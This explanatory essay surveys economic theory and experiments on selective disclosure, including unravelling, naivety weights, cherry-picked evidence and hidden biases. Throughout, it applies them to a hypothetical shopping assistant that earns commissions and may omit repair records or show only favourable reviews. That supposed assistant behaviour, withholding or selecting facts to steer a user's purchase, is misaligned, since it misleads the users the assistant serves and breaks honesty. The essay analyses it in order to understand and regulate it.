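A user might look for signs of a stake in what the assistant tells her. An assistant that volunteers a machine's faults seems disinterested, but *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda 2011) shows why this is weak evidence. In its model, an expert holds a set of arguments, each favouring one of two options. He can prove any argument he shows, but he cannot prove that he has shown them all, and the decision maker doesn't know how many he has. In the basic version, which Dziuda's 2006 working paper of the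 same title sets out in full, the expert either is honest and reveals everything, or wants her to choose one particular option whatever its quality.

The interested expert shows every argument for the option he favors and usually some against it. An honest expert would rarely have arguments on one side only, so a one-sided report looks suspicious. If decision makers distrusted such reports but trusted those that admitted one small drawback, every interested expert would admit one, and doing so would stop being a sign of honesty. Behavior is stable only when decision makers form the same belief from all reports with up to some number of drawbacks.

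Suppose an assistant shows 30 arguments for a washing machine, the number of drawbacks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 70, and a third of assistants have a stake. By Dziuda's equation, an assistant with a stake admits at most about 19 drawbacks, and the user should estimate the share of favourable arguments at 0.61 whether she sees 2 drawbacks or 18. The estimate stays the same because fewer admitted drawbacks mean a better machine if the report is honest but more hidden drawbacks if it isn't, and the two effects cancel exactly. Only an honest assistant would admit 40 drawbacks, so the user can take that report at face value and put the share at 30 out of 70, or 0.43.

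A user who took the report with 2 drawbacks at face value would estimate 0.94, while one who reasons correctly would estimate 0.61. If the assistant has a stake, 0.61 is still too high, because machines with 30 favourable arguments average 0.52. As in the cutoff model, the remaining error comes from not knowing whether the assistant has a stake, rather than from a mistake in reasoning.

If half of assistants had a stake, an assistant with a stake would admit up to about 22 drawbacks, and the belief would fall to 0.57. Dziuda finds that interested experts give more one-sided reports and persuade better when they are rarer. The decision maker still gains overall when they are rare, because she meets honest experts more often. She also does better when she can estimate well how many arguments to expect. She may even prefer a less informed expert if she can estimate more precisely what he has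 left out.

### Facts chosen for one particular user

A user may know that an assistant earns money from sales but not that it chooses which facts to tell her based on what it knows about her. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies sellers who collect personal data to do this. It gives the example of ski resorts that advertise family activities to married Facebook users with children, and parties to younger users. A chat assistant can learn similar details from the conversation.

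In this model, a product has two attributes, and the buyer values it at the sum of what each is worth to her. The seller can show only one attribute, and what it shows is true. A seller that knows nothing about the buyer in effect picks one at random, while a seller with her data shows the one she will like more. A wary buyer expects a seller with her data to do this, so she concludes that the hidden attribute is worth no more to her than the one she sees. An unwary buyer assumes that the hidden attribute is of average value.

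Suppose each attribute is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and the seller shows one worth 0.6. The unwary buyer adds 0.5 for the hidden attribute and values the product at 1.1. The wary buyer adds 0.3, the average of values below 0.6, and gets 0.9. If each buyer's best alternative is worth 1, only the unwary buyer accepts. Hoffmann and colleagues describe unwary buyers both as unaware that firms collect their data and as failing to make the right inference about the hidden attribute. The same formula applies in both cases, so "unwary" covers Anna's failure as well as Ben's.

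Tailoring can leave a wary buyer better off and an unwary one no worse off. When the alternative is worth 1 and the seller shows an attribute at random, the buyer ends up with 1.125 on average. With tailoring, a wary buyer gets 1.148, because knowing the better attribute also tells her something about the other one. An unwary buyer still gets 1.125, because the losses from her extra bad purchases exactly offset the gains from good ones she would otherwise have missed. The seller makes a sale 50% of the time with a random attribute, 56% with tailoring and a wary buyer, and 75% with tailoring and an unwary one.

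Tailoring can also hurt the seller. If the alternative is worth only 0.6, wary buyers accept 84% of tailored offers but would accept 90% of untailored ones. The seller would like to promise not to tailor, but it could easily exploit buyers who believed the promise, so it tailors anyway unless something binds it. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a law requiring consent for data collection could bind the seller, which would hurt wary buyers. They see a case for regulation when a seller without competitors also sets personalized prices, particularly if its customers are unwary.

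### When the direction of the stake is unknown

In the models above, the user knows which way the advisor would lean. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, points out that a person shopping for a washing machine may not know whether the salesman gains more from selling brand A or brand B. The expert in the model knows the truth and can disclose any range of values that contains it, so messages are verifiable but can be vague.

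If the decision maker knows the direction of the expert's bias, unravelling reveals the truth even when she doesn't know the size of the bias. A user in this position would need to know what the advisor's commission rewards, but not the commission rate.

When a decision maker doesn't know the direction of an expert's bias, some experts get exactly the decision they want. Suppose two users ask assistants how much to spend on a washing machine. The right amount is $400 for one and $600 for the other, but each assistant gains most if its user spends $500. Both assistants truthfully answer "between $400 and $600". Neither user can tell whether her assistant wants her to spend more or less than she should, so she picks the middle, $500, which is what both assistants wanted. Mezzetti also finds that a larger average bias helps the decision maker, because disclosures from a more strongly biased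 expert are easier to interpret.

Users can also infer less from silence when they do not know whether the assistant gains from a high guess or a low one. Suppose again that the assistant has the repair record 75% of the time, and that it is equally likely to gain from either. The user should guess 0.50 after silence, even though the machines the assistant is silent about average 0.35 if it gains from a high guess and 0.65 if it gains from a low one.

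If the user learned the direction, she would guess 1/3 or 2/3. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes how this knowledge can mislead a decision maker when the expert is silent because he has no information. Her suspicion moves her guess away from the average, which would have been her best guess. In the example, the user's average squared error for machines without an available record rises from 0.083 to 0.111. Her error over all machines still falls, from 0.052 to 0.037, because the assistant hides fewer records and she reads its silence more accurately. The paper also finds that revealing a small bias can do the decision maker more harm than good.

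Wolinsky (2003), in *Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain*, considers partly verifiable messages, where an expert can prove that something reaches a certain quality but not that it goes no higher. The decision maker doesn't know whether the expert wants a high or a low decision. Lanzi and Mathis (2007), in *Consulting an Expert with Potentially Conflicting Preferences*, summarise the outcome of this model as a combination of what would happen if she knew he wanted a high decision and what would happen if she knew he wanted a low one.

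On the washing machine scale, an assistant that gains from a high guess proves a good record, while one that gains from a low guess proves as little as possible. The user then applies the cutoff formula to a minimal report, with the assistants that gain from a low guess in place of those without a record. If the two kinds are equally common, she should guess 0.41. The burden of proof protects her only against assistants that exaggerate. Lanzi and Mathis study a yes-or-no decision with the same kind of evidence and find that an expert less eager to go ahead than the decision maker can get his way by withholding favourable facts, even when she knows his preferences.

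### Claims that nobody can check

In cheap talk, where messages are unverifiable, hiding the bias can help the user. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel (1982), an expert wants the decision to exceed the truth by a fixed amount, called the bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, an expert with a known bias above 1/4 conveys nothing, while one with a bias between 1/12 and 1/4 can credibly distinguish two levels, such as "poor" and "good". Morgan and Stocken (2003) extended the model to an expert who may be biased or benevolent.

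Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare cheap talk when the expert must disclose his bias with cheap talk when he need not. Both parties often do better without disclosure, because hiding the bias lets the more biased expert communicate more precisely. When the possible biases point in opposite directions, the less biased expert may also communicate more precisely.

A user can sometimes learn more from an assistant when she doesn't know which way it leans. Suppose an assistant wants her guess of the machine's score to be either 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, with equal probability. If she knew which, she would learn nothing from it, and her average squared error would be 0.083. If she doesn't know, she can guess 0.34 after "poor" and 0.66 after "good". An assistant that leans upwards then says "poor" when the true score is below 0.2, and one that leans downwards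 says it when the score is below 0.8. Neither would gain by switching words, and her average squared error falls to 0.058. Her guesses allow for both kinds of assistant, which keeps them moderate enough for both kinds to use the words informatively.

Mezzetti's result implies that if the same assistant knew the score and could prove it, revealing the direction of its bias to the user would eliminate her error. Whether a user gains from knowing the stake therefore depends partly on whether she can check the facts. The case for requiring assistants to reveal their commissions would be stronger if they also had to link to their evidence.

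### What news about the conflict is worth

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, ask how much a decision maker should find out about a conflict before taking advice. In their main example, a firm's headquarters sets the capacity of a new product line with advice from a regional manager. The manager knows local conditions and wants more capacity than headquarters does, by an amount that grows with future demand. Neither side knows future demand, but headquarters can commission a study that both will see. The study can show that the conflict is larger or smaller than expected, but it can't reduce the conflict on average.

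With cheap talk, their formulas imply that news of the true conflict sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, even leaving aside its direct use as a forecast. For example, an expected conflict of 0.15 gives an average squared error of 0.0433 about local conditions. If the true conflict is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, revealing it lowers the error to 0.0417, because the manager tells the whole truth when there is no conflict. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, revealing it raises the error to 0.0458, because the manager still distinguishes two levels of local conditions at either value, and the precision lost at 0.2 exceeds the precision gained at 0.1.

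The best study of the conflict may reveal only part of what it could. In Jain and Roy's main example, full information would let the manager make five distinctions in the advice when demand is weak and none when it is strong. A less precise report does better, allowing four distinctions after one result and two after the other. But if a neutral mediator passes on the manager's advice in the best possible way, full information about the conflict is always best.

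These results only partly apply to hidden commissions. In Jain and Roy's model, the advisor doesn't know the size of the conflict before the study either, as when a manufacturer has yet to announce a sales bonus. A company that already takes a fee knows about it, so its case is closer to the one Li and Madarász study.

Jain and Roy also consider a decision maker who commits in advance to how she will respond to advice. She can handle small conflicts of interest by limiting the advisor's discretion, and may prefer not to learn about the conflict unless it could be large. A user who sets a price ceiling before consulting a shopping assistant is in a similar position. She might not act differently if she learned that the assistant earned a small commission, but a large one would give her a reason to stop letting it influence how much she spends.

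## Do people treat silence as bad news?

Ben, the user who knows about the commission but infers nothing from the missing repair record, is hypothetical. To measure how common his mistake is, an experimenter has to rule out other reasons for a wrong guess. The receiver must know the sender's stake, know that the sender has the information, and notice that it is missing. Jin and colleagues' five-number game meets all three conditions, so a receiver who infers too little from silence there is making Ben's mistake, not Anna's.

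### Guessing a hidden number

Jin and colleagues ran the game with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. A secret number from 1 to 5 replaced the repair grade, and senders could report it or say nothing. Everyone played 45 rounds, and a computer paired people at random each round. In some sessions, people kept the same role throughout, while in others the computer assigned new roles each round. In some of the sessions with changing roles, the computer also told each pair the secret number after the receiver guessed.

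Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time, a 3 more than 80%, a 2 in 44.5% of cases and a 1 in 11.0%. If unravelling had worked fully, they would have reported every 2 as well. These figures come from the 2018 version of the study. In the online appendix to their 2021 article, Jin and colleagues give the same rates and guesses for the sessions with changing roles and no feedback.

Receivers treated silence as bad news but didn't lower their guesses enough. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3. In the sessions without feedback, receivers who met silence guessed 2.24 on average with fixed roles and 2.28 with changing roles, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.73 and 1.80. Their guesses moved only about 60% of the way from 3 to the true average. In the sessions with feedback, the average guess was 1.90 and the true average was 1.68.

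The hidden numbers averaged more than 1, the best guess in theory, because real senders also hid many 2s and a few higher numbers. A receiver who always guessed 1 when the sender stayed silent would have been 0.7 to 0.8 too low on average.

Given how receivers guessed, senders had little reason to disclose more than they did. With fixed roles, a sender with a 1 got an average guess of 2.24 by not reporting it and 1.25 by reporting it. A sender with a 2 got about the same guess either way, since some receivers guessed too high even when they could see the 2. Only senders with a 3 or higher clearly gained by reporting.

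### Could carelessness or kindness explain the guesses?

Receivers might guess badly because the money at stake is too small to make them think. To check, Jin and colleagues asked the 57 receivers with fixed roles to make one more guess, for ten times the usual pay, about a number that an earlier sender had hidden. In the ordinary rounds, receivers had lost 10.5% of what the best available guess would have earned them. At the higher pay, they lost 9.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Senders also made their choices again at the higher pay, and their losses fell from 5.5% to 3.4%. The extra money seems to have made senders more careful, but it did little for receivers. Each receiver made only one such guess, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

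Some receivers might also have been confused, or might have guessed high to be generous to the sender. Their guesses about numbers they could see help show how common this was, because a selfish receiver who understood the game would repeat the number. After excluding 14 people who got most of these guesses wrong, Jin and colleagues estimate that 5% to 11% of guesses were random, depending on the session, and that concern for the sender's earnings influenced about 4%. Neither share is large enough to explain the high guesses after silence.

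The researchers also directly tested whether generosity was raising people's guesses. In extra sessions at New York University, 26 people guessed a hidden number again, this time without affecting any sender's pay. Their guesses should have fallen if generosity had been raising them, but they rose by 0.21, which could be chance in so small a group. Among 35 people at the same university, attitudes to risk had no clear connection with guesses after silence.

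### How large is the naivety weight?

The naivety weight has a counterpart in cursed equilibrium, a theory Eyster and Rabin published in 2005. A "cursed" player knows how often other players take each action but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. In the number game, a fully cursed receiver knows how often senders skip but believes they skip a 5 as often as a 1. She therefore learns nothing about the number from silence and guesses 3. A partly cursed receiver puts weight *w* on this belief and the rest on the correct one.

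Senders in a cursed equilibrium anticipate how receivers will respond, so a moderate weight *w* can stop unravelling early. Suppose *w* is 0.4 and senders hide every 1 and 2. The hidden numbers average 1.5, and receivers guess 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.1. A sender with a 2 is then slightly better off staying silent, while a sender with a 3 still reports. If *w* is below one third, the guess falls below 2, so senders with a 2 also report and only 1s stay hidden. In the experiment, senders reported most 3s and fewer than half of the 2s, close to what a weight slightly above one third would produce.

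Jin and colleagues also ran sessions in which 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10. The face-value guess was then 5.5, the hidden numbers averaged 2.62, and receivers guessed 3.42. Jin and colleagues do not turn these averages into a weight, but the formula for mixing the two beliefs gives one:

3.42 = *w* × 5.5 + (1 − *w*) × 2.62

The solution is *w* = 0.80 ÷ 2.88, or about 0.28. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other sessions.

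| Sessions | Face-value guess | True average of hidden numbers | Average guess after silence | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers, fixed roles, no feedback | 3 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.40 |
| Five numbers, changing roles, no feedback | 3 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 0.40 |
| The same at New York University (212 people) | 3 | 1.63 | 2.08 | 0.33 |
| Ten numbers, changing roles, no feedback | 5.5 | 2.62 | 3.42 | 0.28 |
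| Five numbers, changing roles, feedback | 3 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.16 |

These weights are rough. Someone who guesses at random also averages 3 in the five-number game, so confusion looks like naivety in this calculation. If 11% of guesses in the fixed-role sessions were random, the weight for the remaining guesses would be about 0.33 instead of 0.40. The payoffs have the opposite effect because they reward a guess slightly below the average of the hidden numbers, so a receiver who guesses exactly that average is already a little too trusting.

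Jin and colleagues' own estimates, which allow for confusion and generosity, are very imprecise. They put the weight between 4% and 59% with fixed roles, between 3% and 56% with changing roles, and between 0.1% and 14% with feedback. The ranges are wide because receivers could guess only in half units. Any weight from 4% to 59% makes 2 the best available guess, so a guess of 2 could come from either a slightly naive receiver or a very naive one.

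An average weight may also describe few people accurately. When Jin and colleagues estimated a weight for each receiver, most were close to 0 or 1. The 2018 abstract described receivers in general as insufficiently sceptical, while the abstract of the 2021 article says that "many" are.

The average guess is not enough to predict how many people will make a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy. Suppose people buy only if they guess at least 3. If everyone guessed 2.24 after silence, nobody would buy. If 40% guessed 3 and the rest guessed 1.73, the average would still be 2.24, but 40% would buy. A company deciding whether its assistant should omit repair records would therefore care about the share of people who take silence at face value.

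### What receivers believe about senders

Ben could be misjudging how senders behave, or he could know how they behave and fail to use that knowledge. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked people how often senders had reported each number. In the sessions without feedback, people thought senders had reported about 27% of 2s, when the true rate was about 42%. They also underestimated the rate for 3s. Someone who believes that senders often hide a 3 will not be very worried by silence, and people who held such beliefs did guess higher. At least part of the mistake therefore comes from what receivers believe about senders. However, Jin and colleagues did not pay people for accurate answers, and they asked only after play had ended, so people may have been describing the last few rounds.

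Senders understood receivers much better. When they were asked what receivers guessed after silence, they answered 2.27 on average with fixed roles and 2.14 with changing roles, close to the true averages of 2.24 and 2.28. More than 85% of their decisions to report or skip were consistent with these answers.

In the changing-role sessions, almost everyone had been both a sender and a receiver by the fifth round, yet they guessed no better after silence than people who had only ever been receivers. As senders they hid low numbers, but as receivers they still guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it involves hypothetical thinking. A sender sees one number, while a receiver has to imagine what a sender would have done with each of five possible numbers. If this is right, a user who doesn't mention scratches when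 she sells her own things second-hand may still overlook what a shopping assistant leaves out of its answers.

Jin and colleagues also showed everyone in the changing-role sessions how many times senders had reported and hidden each number, which is enough to calculate the average hidden number. Over the next five rounds, the average guess after silence rose from 2.13 to 2.17 in the sessions without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 in those with it. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were in the wrong direction. Jin and colleagues had reported in the abstract of the 2015 version that showing people disclosure rates improved their inferences.

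The later result suggests that publishing how often an assistant omits good and poor repair records may not help users much. Many users might do better if the tester instead published how often an unmentioned record is poor, for example that 82% of the machines whose record the assistant doesn't mention have a poor one.

### Learning from feedback

Telling receivers the hidden number after every guess worked much better. In the first 15 rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 2.19 after silence when the hidden numbers averaged 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50 when the average was 1.46. By the arithmetic above, the naivety weight fell from about 0.27 to 0.02. Receivers with changing roles and no feedback still guessed 2.09 in the last 15 rounds, when the average was 1.67.

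Jin and colleagues traced the improvement to receivers learning from their own mistakes. A receiver who saw that she had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender was silent. Senders then had less to gain from silence and disclosed more. In the last five rounds with feedback, they reported every 3 and two thirds of the 2s, so unravelling was well under way.

People seem to have learned to guess low without learning why low guesses were right. After 45 rounds of feedback, they still thought senders had reported only 32% of 2s, when senders had actually reported 50%. What they learned may therefore not carry over to new situations. According to Jin and colleagues, Li and Schipper found in a similar experiment that people had trouble applying what they had learned to a game with a different number of possible values. A user who had learned to distrust an assistant's silence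 about washing machines might have to learn the same lesson again when choosing health insurance.

A washing machine buyer would also learn slowly. Participants in the experiment saw the exact hidden number after every guess, but she finds out about reliability over several years, from one machine, and may never see the record that the assistant left out. Jin and colleagues make a similar point about houses and cars, which people buy too rarely to learn from their mistakes. They expect feedback to work better for products like cereal, because a buyer notices at once whether it is crunchy and soon buys another box.

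### Films that critics did not see

Film releases provide a test outside the laboratory of whether people notice silence. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but they sometimes withhold one they expect critics to dislike. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that, among 1,303 widely released films, withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box office revenue. Audiences also seemed disappointed afterwards, as if they had expected a better film.

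The test compares withheld films with reviewed films of similar quality, budget, advertising and genre. If moviegoers read missing reviews correctly, a poor film should earn about the same whether critics have panned it or have not seen it. Higher revenue for the withheld film suggests that some people overestimated its quality when they bought tickets. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), a companion paper by the same economists, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, reports that critics eventually rated withheld films an average of 32 points lower than other films on a scale from 0 to 100, so moviegoers could have inferred a lot from a missing review.

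An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, covering 856 films, reported that films withheld from critics before release earned 15% more than similar films in the domestic market, but no more abroad or in DVD sales. This fits the explanation that some moviegoers don't treat missing reviews as bad news, because critics review a withheld film within days of its release, so later audiences can read the reviews. The draft estimated that moviegoers reason only one or two steps ahead about why a studio would withhold a film.

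Brown and colleagues warn that they have no evidence that withholding causes the extra revenue, and point out that an acclaimed film would probably not earn more if the studio hid it from critics. Another possible explanation is that studios choose to withhold films whose audiences don't care about reviews. Suspense and horror films, for example, are especially common among withheld films. The comparison allows for genre, but two horror films can have very different audiences.

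If moviegoers generally took missing reviews at face value, studios would gain by withholding every below-average film from critics, yet they withheld only about one film in ten. Studios may have overestimated how suspicious audiences would be. The share of films withheld rose from about 6% in 2000–2005 to about 18% in 2006–2009, and Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning. Alternatively, withholding may be profitable for only a small group of films, most of which the studios had already identified.

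Even if withholding does raise revenue, an economist cannot tell from box-office figures alone whether moviegoers are making Anna's mistake or Ben's. Those who resemble Anna may not notice that there are no reviews, or may not know that the studio could have shown the film to critics. Those who resemble Ben see that the studio has kept critics away but still expect an average film.

### When the best also stay silent

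Business schools choose which of their published rankings to display. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the websites of 240 American schools in spring 2012 and found that 65% mentioned at least one ranking. The top schools did so least often, although unravelling predicts that they would do so most often. Schools ranked 26th to 50th were 66 percentage points more likely than the top ten to mention a ranking from one of five major publications. Further down the list, disclosure became less common, which is closer to what unravelling predicts.

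One explanation for why top schools don't display their rankings is countersignalling. A very good school can stay silent to show it is confident that applicants will hear good things about it elsewhere, which a middling school cannot risk. Another is that applicants already know the top schools are good, so displaying a ranking tells them nothing new. Luca and Smith found that schools which the *New York Times* mentions more often were less likely to display rankings, which fits both explanations. Similarly, the American Economic Association describes a study in which many of the cleanest restaurants in a city did not disclose their inspection scores.

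An applicant who assumed the worst from a famous school's silence would be badly wrong. A user could make the same mistake when a shopping assistant doesn't mention the reliability of a brand well known for being reliable. Assuming the worst makes more sense when the user has no other source of information about the product.

Luca and Smith found that 72% of the schools that mentioned a ranking made it look better than it was by leaving out details. For example, they wrote "top 20" when the school was ranked 20th, or "top-ranked" when it was top-ranked only within its region. Under Grossman's rule for vague claims, applicants should read "top 20" as exactly 20th. Schools also chose which sources to cite. The Princeton Review publishes an unranked list of good business schools, and 30% of the schools missing from the main *U.S. News* ranking advertised their place on that list, while none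 of the top 50 did.

Luca and Smith recorded what schools displayed but not what applicants concluded from it. Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026) describes later research in which prospective students could take a school's absence from a ranking at face value, as neutral. However, the publisher may have left the school out, in which case the school hid nothing.

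### Auctions, partial disclosure and wishful thinking

In some experiments, unravelling works roughly as the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which sellers decided whether to reveal an item's quality before buyers bid for it. Both the quality of the unrevealed items and the prices buyers paid for them unravelled. In a 1999 experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers' reports also converged on what the theory predicts.

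The auction may explain part of the 1989 result. When the winner pays her own bid, bidders usually offer less than they think the item is worth, so a low price for an unrevealed item does not show that they expected low quality. Jin and colleagues mention that auctions leave room for other biases, and in their own game the receiver simply guesses. This is also closer to the position of an AI assistant's user, who decides alone, without rival bidders to learn from.

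The number game is also simple in that every receiver knows 1 is the worst number. In an experiment published in 2018, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet studied senders whose payoffs did not always rise with the hidden value, and allowed vague reports as well as exact ones. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters found in 2011 that senders with middling news sometimes gave vague messages, and that receivers drew the wrong conclusions from them. Their senders could also lie, so receivers had to consider lies as well as omissions.

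An assistant's answer usually includes several facts and omits others, whereas a sender in the number game reveals everything or nothing. The laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* is closer to the assistant's case. Its senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. Those with two disclosed more of their unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of missing information, particularly if only one of the two attributes was disclosed. Receivers did not become more suspicious, and they judged the missing attribute without considering that the same sender had chosen to show the other one. A user makes this mistake if she sees the price and energy rating of a washing machine and treats the missing repair record as a separate matter.

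Suspicion may also depend on what the receiver would like to be true. Hagenbach and Saucet (2024), in *Motivated Skepticism*, argue that people are less sceptical about missing information when they would rather not reach the sceptical conclusion. Receivers in the number game had no reason to hope for a 5, since they earned the same for a correct guess whatever the number was. A user who already likes a particular washing machine has a reason to hope it is good, so her naivety weight could be higher than those measured in the laboratory.

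## Do people correct for favourable facts picked from a larger pool?

When an assistant fills its answer with the most favourable facts it has, the user sees no gap like the blank in the number game, so nothing prompts her to correct for selection. An earlier section explains what she should believe when a sender shows the best *K* of its *N* pieces of evidence. Economists have only recently begun to test whether people's beliefs come close to this.

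### Balls from an urn

Farina and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023 with 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University. A computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn holds balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in the yellow urn 10% are As and 45% are Ds. The sender sees the colour of the urn and *N* balls drawn from it, and can show the receiver up to *K* of them. The receiver then states how likely it is that the urn is red. The sender earns more the higher the stated probability is, whatever the colour, while the receiver does best by stating what she believes. In the washing machine example, the red urn is a good machine and the balls are owners' reviews.

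The six treatments varied how many balls the sender could show (one or three) and how many were in the pool they chose from (exactly that number, 10 or 50). Both players knew both numbers. Each person took part in one treatment and kept the same role for 30 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each round. After every round, both players saw the urn's colour and all the balls in the pool. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when everyone had had some practice.

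When the pool was no larger than the message, senders could only conceal balls. They showed 66% of the balls they could have shown when the limit was one and 63% when it was three. Theory predicts at least 78% and 73%, even if senders hide their Ds. With pools of 10 or 50, senders filled between 95% and 100% of the available places, because they nearly always had good balls to show.

To measure how favourable the messages were, Farina and colleagues scored each ball from 4 for an A down to 1 for a D, and counted a missing ball as 1. A sender who picked balls at random would average 2.5. When the pool held 50 balls, senders averaged 3.61 if they could show one ball and 3.54 if they could show three. Senders who always showed their best balls would have averaged almost 4 in both cases.

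### Senders who hold back

Part of the shortfall comes from a minority of senders whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". When the urn was red, they showed their best balls like everyone else. When it was yellow, they held back their As and often showed their worst balls. Showing the As would not have been lying, since every ball was real, but they seem to have disliked creating a false impression. Among senders who could show three balls, they made up 9% with a pool of 10 and 17% with a pool of 50.

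The scrupulous senders earned about 51 points a round with the pool of 50, compared with 65 for senders who simply showed their best balls. They also made the evidence more informative. Farina and colleagues measure this by the correlation between the urn's colour and the guesses of an ideal receiver who knows how senders behave on average. For three balls from a pool of 50, the correlation was 0.39, compared with a predicted 0.22.

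A receiver facing a random human sender should therefore trust three As a little more than the theory suggests. A chatbot user has less reason to, even if some operators are scrupulous, because one operator's choices apply to all of its assistant's conversations. Its users don't face a mix of scrupulous and selfish senders.

### How far receivers corrected

In the simplest case, receivers saw a single A. When the sender had only one ball, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives for a ball drawn at random. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they put the chance at 0.64, so they clearly understood that an A meant less when it was picked from a larger pool.

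It should have meant almost nothing. Nearly every pool of 50 contains an A, so if all senders had shown one whenever they could, the right answer would have been 0.50. Because some senders held back, the best answer was slightly higher, about 0.55 according to the line that Farina and colleagues fitted to their data. They don't calculate a naivety weight, but the formula used for the number game gives one:

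0.64 = *w* × 0.82 + (1 − *w*) × 0.55

The solution is *w* = 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or about one third. This is within the range of weights found in the number game when players received no feedback (0.28 to 0.40).

Receivers also adjusted too little for other messages. When the pool grew to 10 or 50, they lowered their guesses about equally favourable messages by 17 to 28 points out of 100, but should have lowered them by 26 to 43. They made about two thirds of the necessary adjustment in three of the four comparisons, and 80% of it in the fourth, which involved three balls from a pool of 10.

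The next table shows how many points too high the average guess was. A message is full if the sender used every available place. In the first two rows, a full message contains everything the sender had, so it involves no selection.

| Balls the sender could show | Error after a full message | Error after an empty message | Error over all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| 3 of 3 | −3.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
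| 1 of 10 | 11.6 | almost no cases | 11.7 |
| 1 of 50 | 10.1 | almost no cases | 10.0 |
| 3 of 10 | 4.7 | almost no cases | 5.3 |
| 3 of 50 | 11.3 | almost no cases | 12.1 |

Receivers guessed most accurately when they saw everything the sender had. Their guesses were 10 to 15 points too high after an empty message and 5 to 12 points too high after selected evidence. The difference between these errors could be chance in all but one comparison. In the pair of treatments with three balls and pools of 3 and 10, receivers erred less after selected evidence than after an empty message.

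Selection still did more damage overall because it was much more common. Receivers encountered concealment about a third of the time even when it was the sender's only tool, whereas nearly every message they saw from a large pool had been selected.

Farina and colleagues think a single habit may explain both errors. In their model, a fixed share of receivers take what they see at face value, inferring nothing from a blank and treating selected balls as random, while everyone else reasons correctly. The model's errors vary across treatments much as the real ones do. If the model is right, a user who doesn't wonder about a missing repair record will also tend to take three glowing reviews at face value.

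The errors wasted a good deal of information. With three balls from a pool of 10, an ideal receiver's guesses would have had a correlation of 0.82 with the colour of the urn, but actual guesses had a correlation of 0.62. With a pool of 50, the correlations were 0.39 for an ideal receiver and 0.15 for actual guesses.

Receivers in the urn game got feedback after every round, and in many treatments they became more sceptical as the session went on, but their guesses were still too high at the end. This is a little surprising, because feedback after every guess in the number game brought the naivety weight down to about 0.02 by the last 15 rounds. The errors probably lasted longer in the urn game because its feedback was harder to learn from. Someone who guesses 3 and learns that the number was 1 can see her mistake, but someone who says 64% and learns that the urn was yellow may have been wrong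 or just unlucky.

### Would a disclosure rule help?

A law requiring senders to fill the available space does little when the pool is large. In the urn game, senders with pools of 10 or 50 already filled almost all of that space.

The rule can do more when the pool is no larger than the message, but it also has a drawback. A deception-averse sender who draws an A from a yellow urn can no longer withhold it. Farina and colleagues calculate that an ideal receiver would do slightly worse under the rule, with the correlation falling from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three.

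Real receivers could still gain from the rule, since they respond better to a ball that nobody selected than to a blank. Farina and colleagues simulated the treatment with one ball and a pool of one, using senders who were 55% self-interested, 18% deception averse and 27% in between, as in the data. Without the rule, the correlation between the colour and the receivers' guesses was 0.32. With the rule, it stayed at 0.32 if receivers reacted to each ball as before, and rose to 0.34 if their guesses were right on average. The true effect could lie outside this range, because nobody in the experiment played under the rule and the researchers had to assume how receivers would react to it.

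Rules against selection itself are harder to design. To prove that a sender is selecting, a regulator has to inspect how it chooses its facts or collect enough of its messages to find a pattern. Farina and colleagues discuss some indirect approaches:

- A rule could name the facts that the sender must disclose, which in effect shrinks the pool. But a smaller pool isn't always better for the receiver. With three balls to show, senders conveyed more from a pool of 10 than from a pool of 3.
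- A rule could require more facts. Farina and colleagues say that this always benefits receivers, unless it overloads their attention. Their data support them for a pool of 10, where going from one ball to three raised the correlation for actual guesses from 0.26 to 0.62. With a pool of 50 it went from 0.23 to 0.15, a fall that could be chance but is certainly no sign of a benefit.
- A rule could require a summary of everything, as nutrition labels do for food. The average score across all of a machine's reviews would leave an assistant nothing to pick from, although it loses detail and somebody has to check it.

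### Numbers that never come to mind

Receivers in the urn game might have gone wrong because they misjudged the sender's behaviour or because they didn't think about the balls they couldn't see. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) separates these possibilities by removing the human sender. In this experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer program selects the evidence by a rule the participant knows, and the program gains nothing from the participant's answer.

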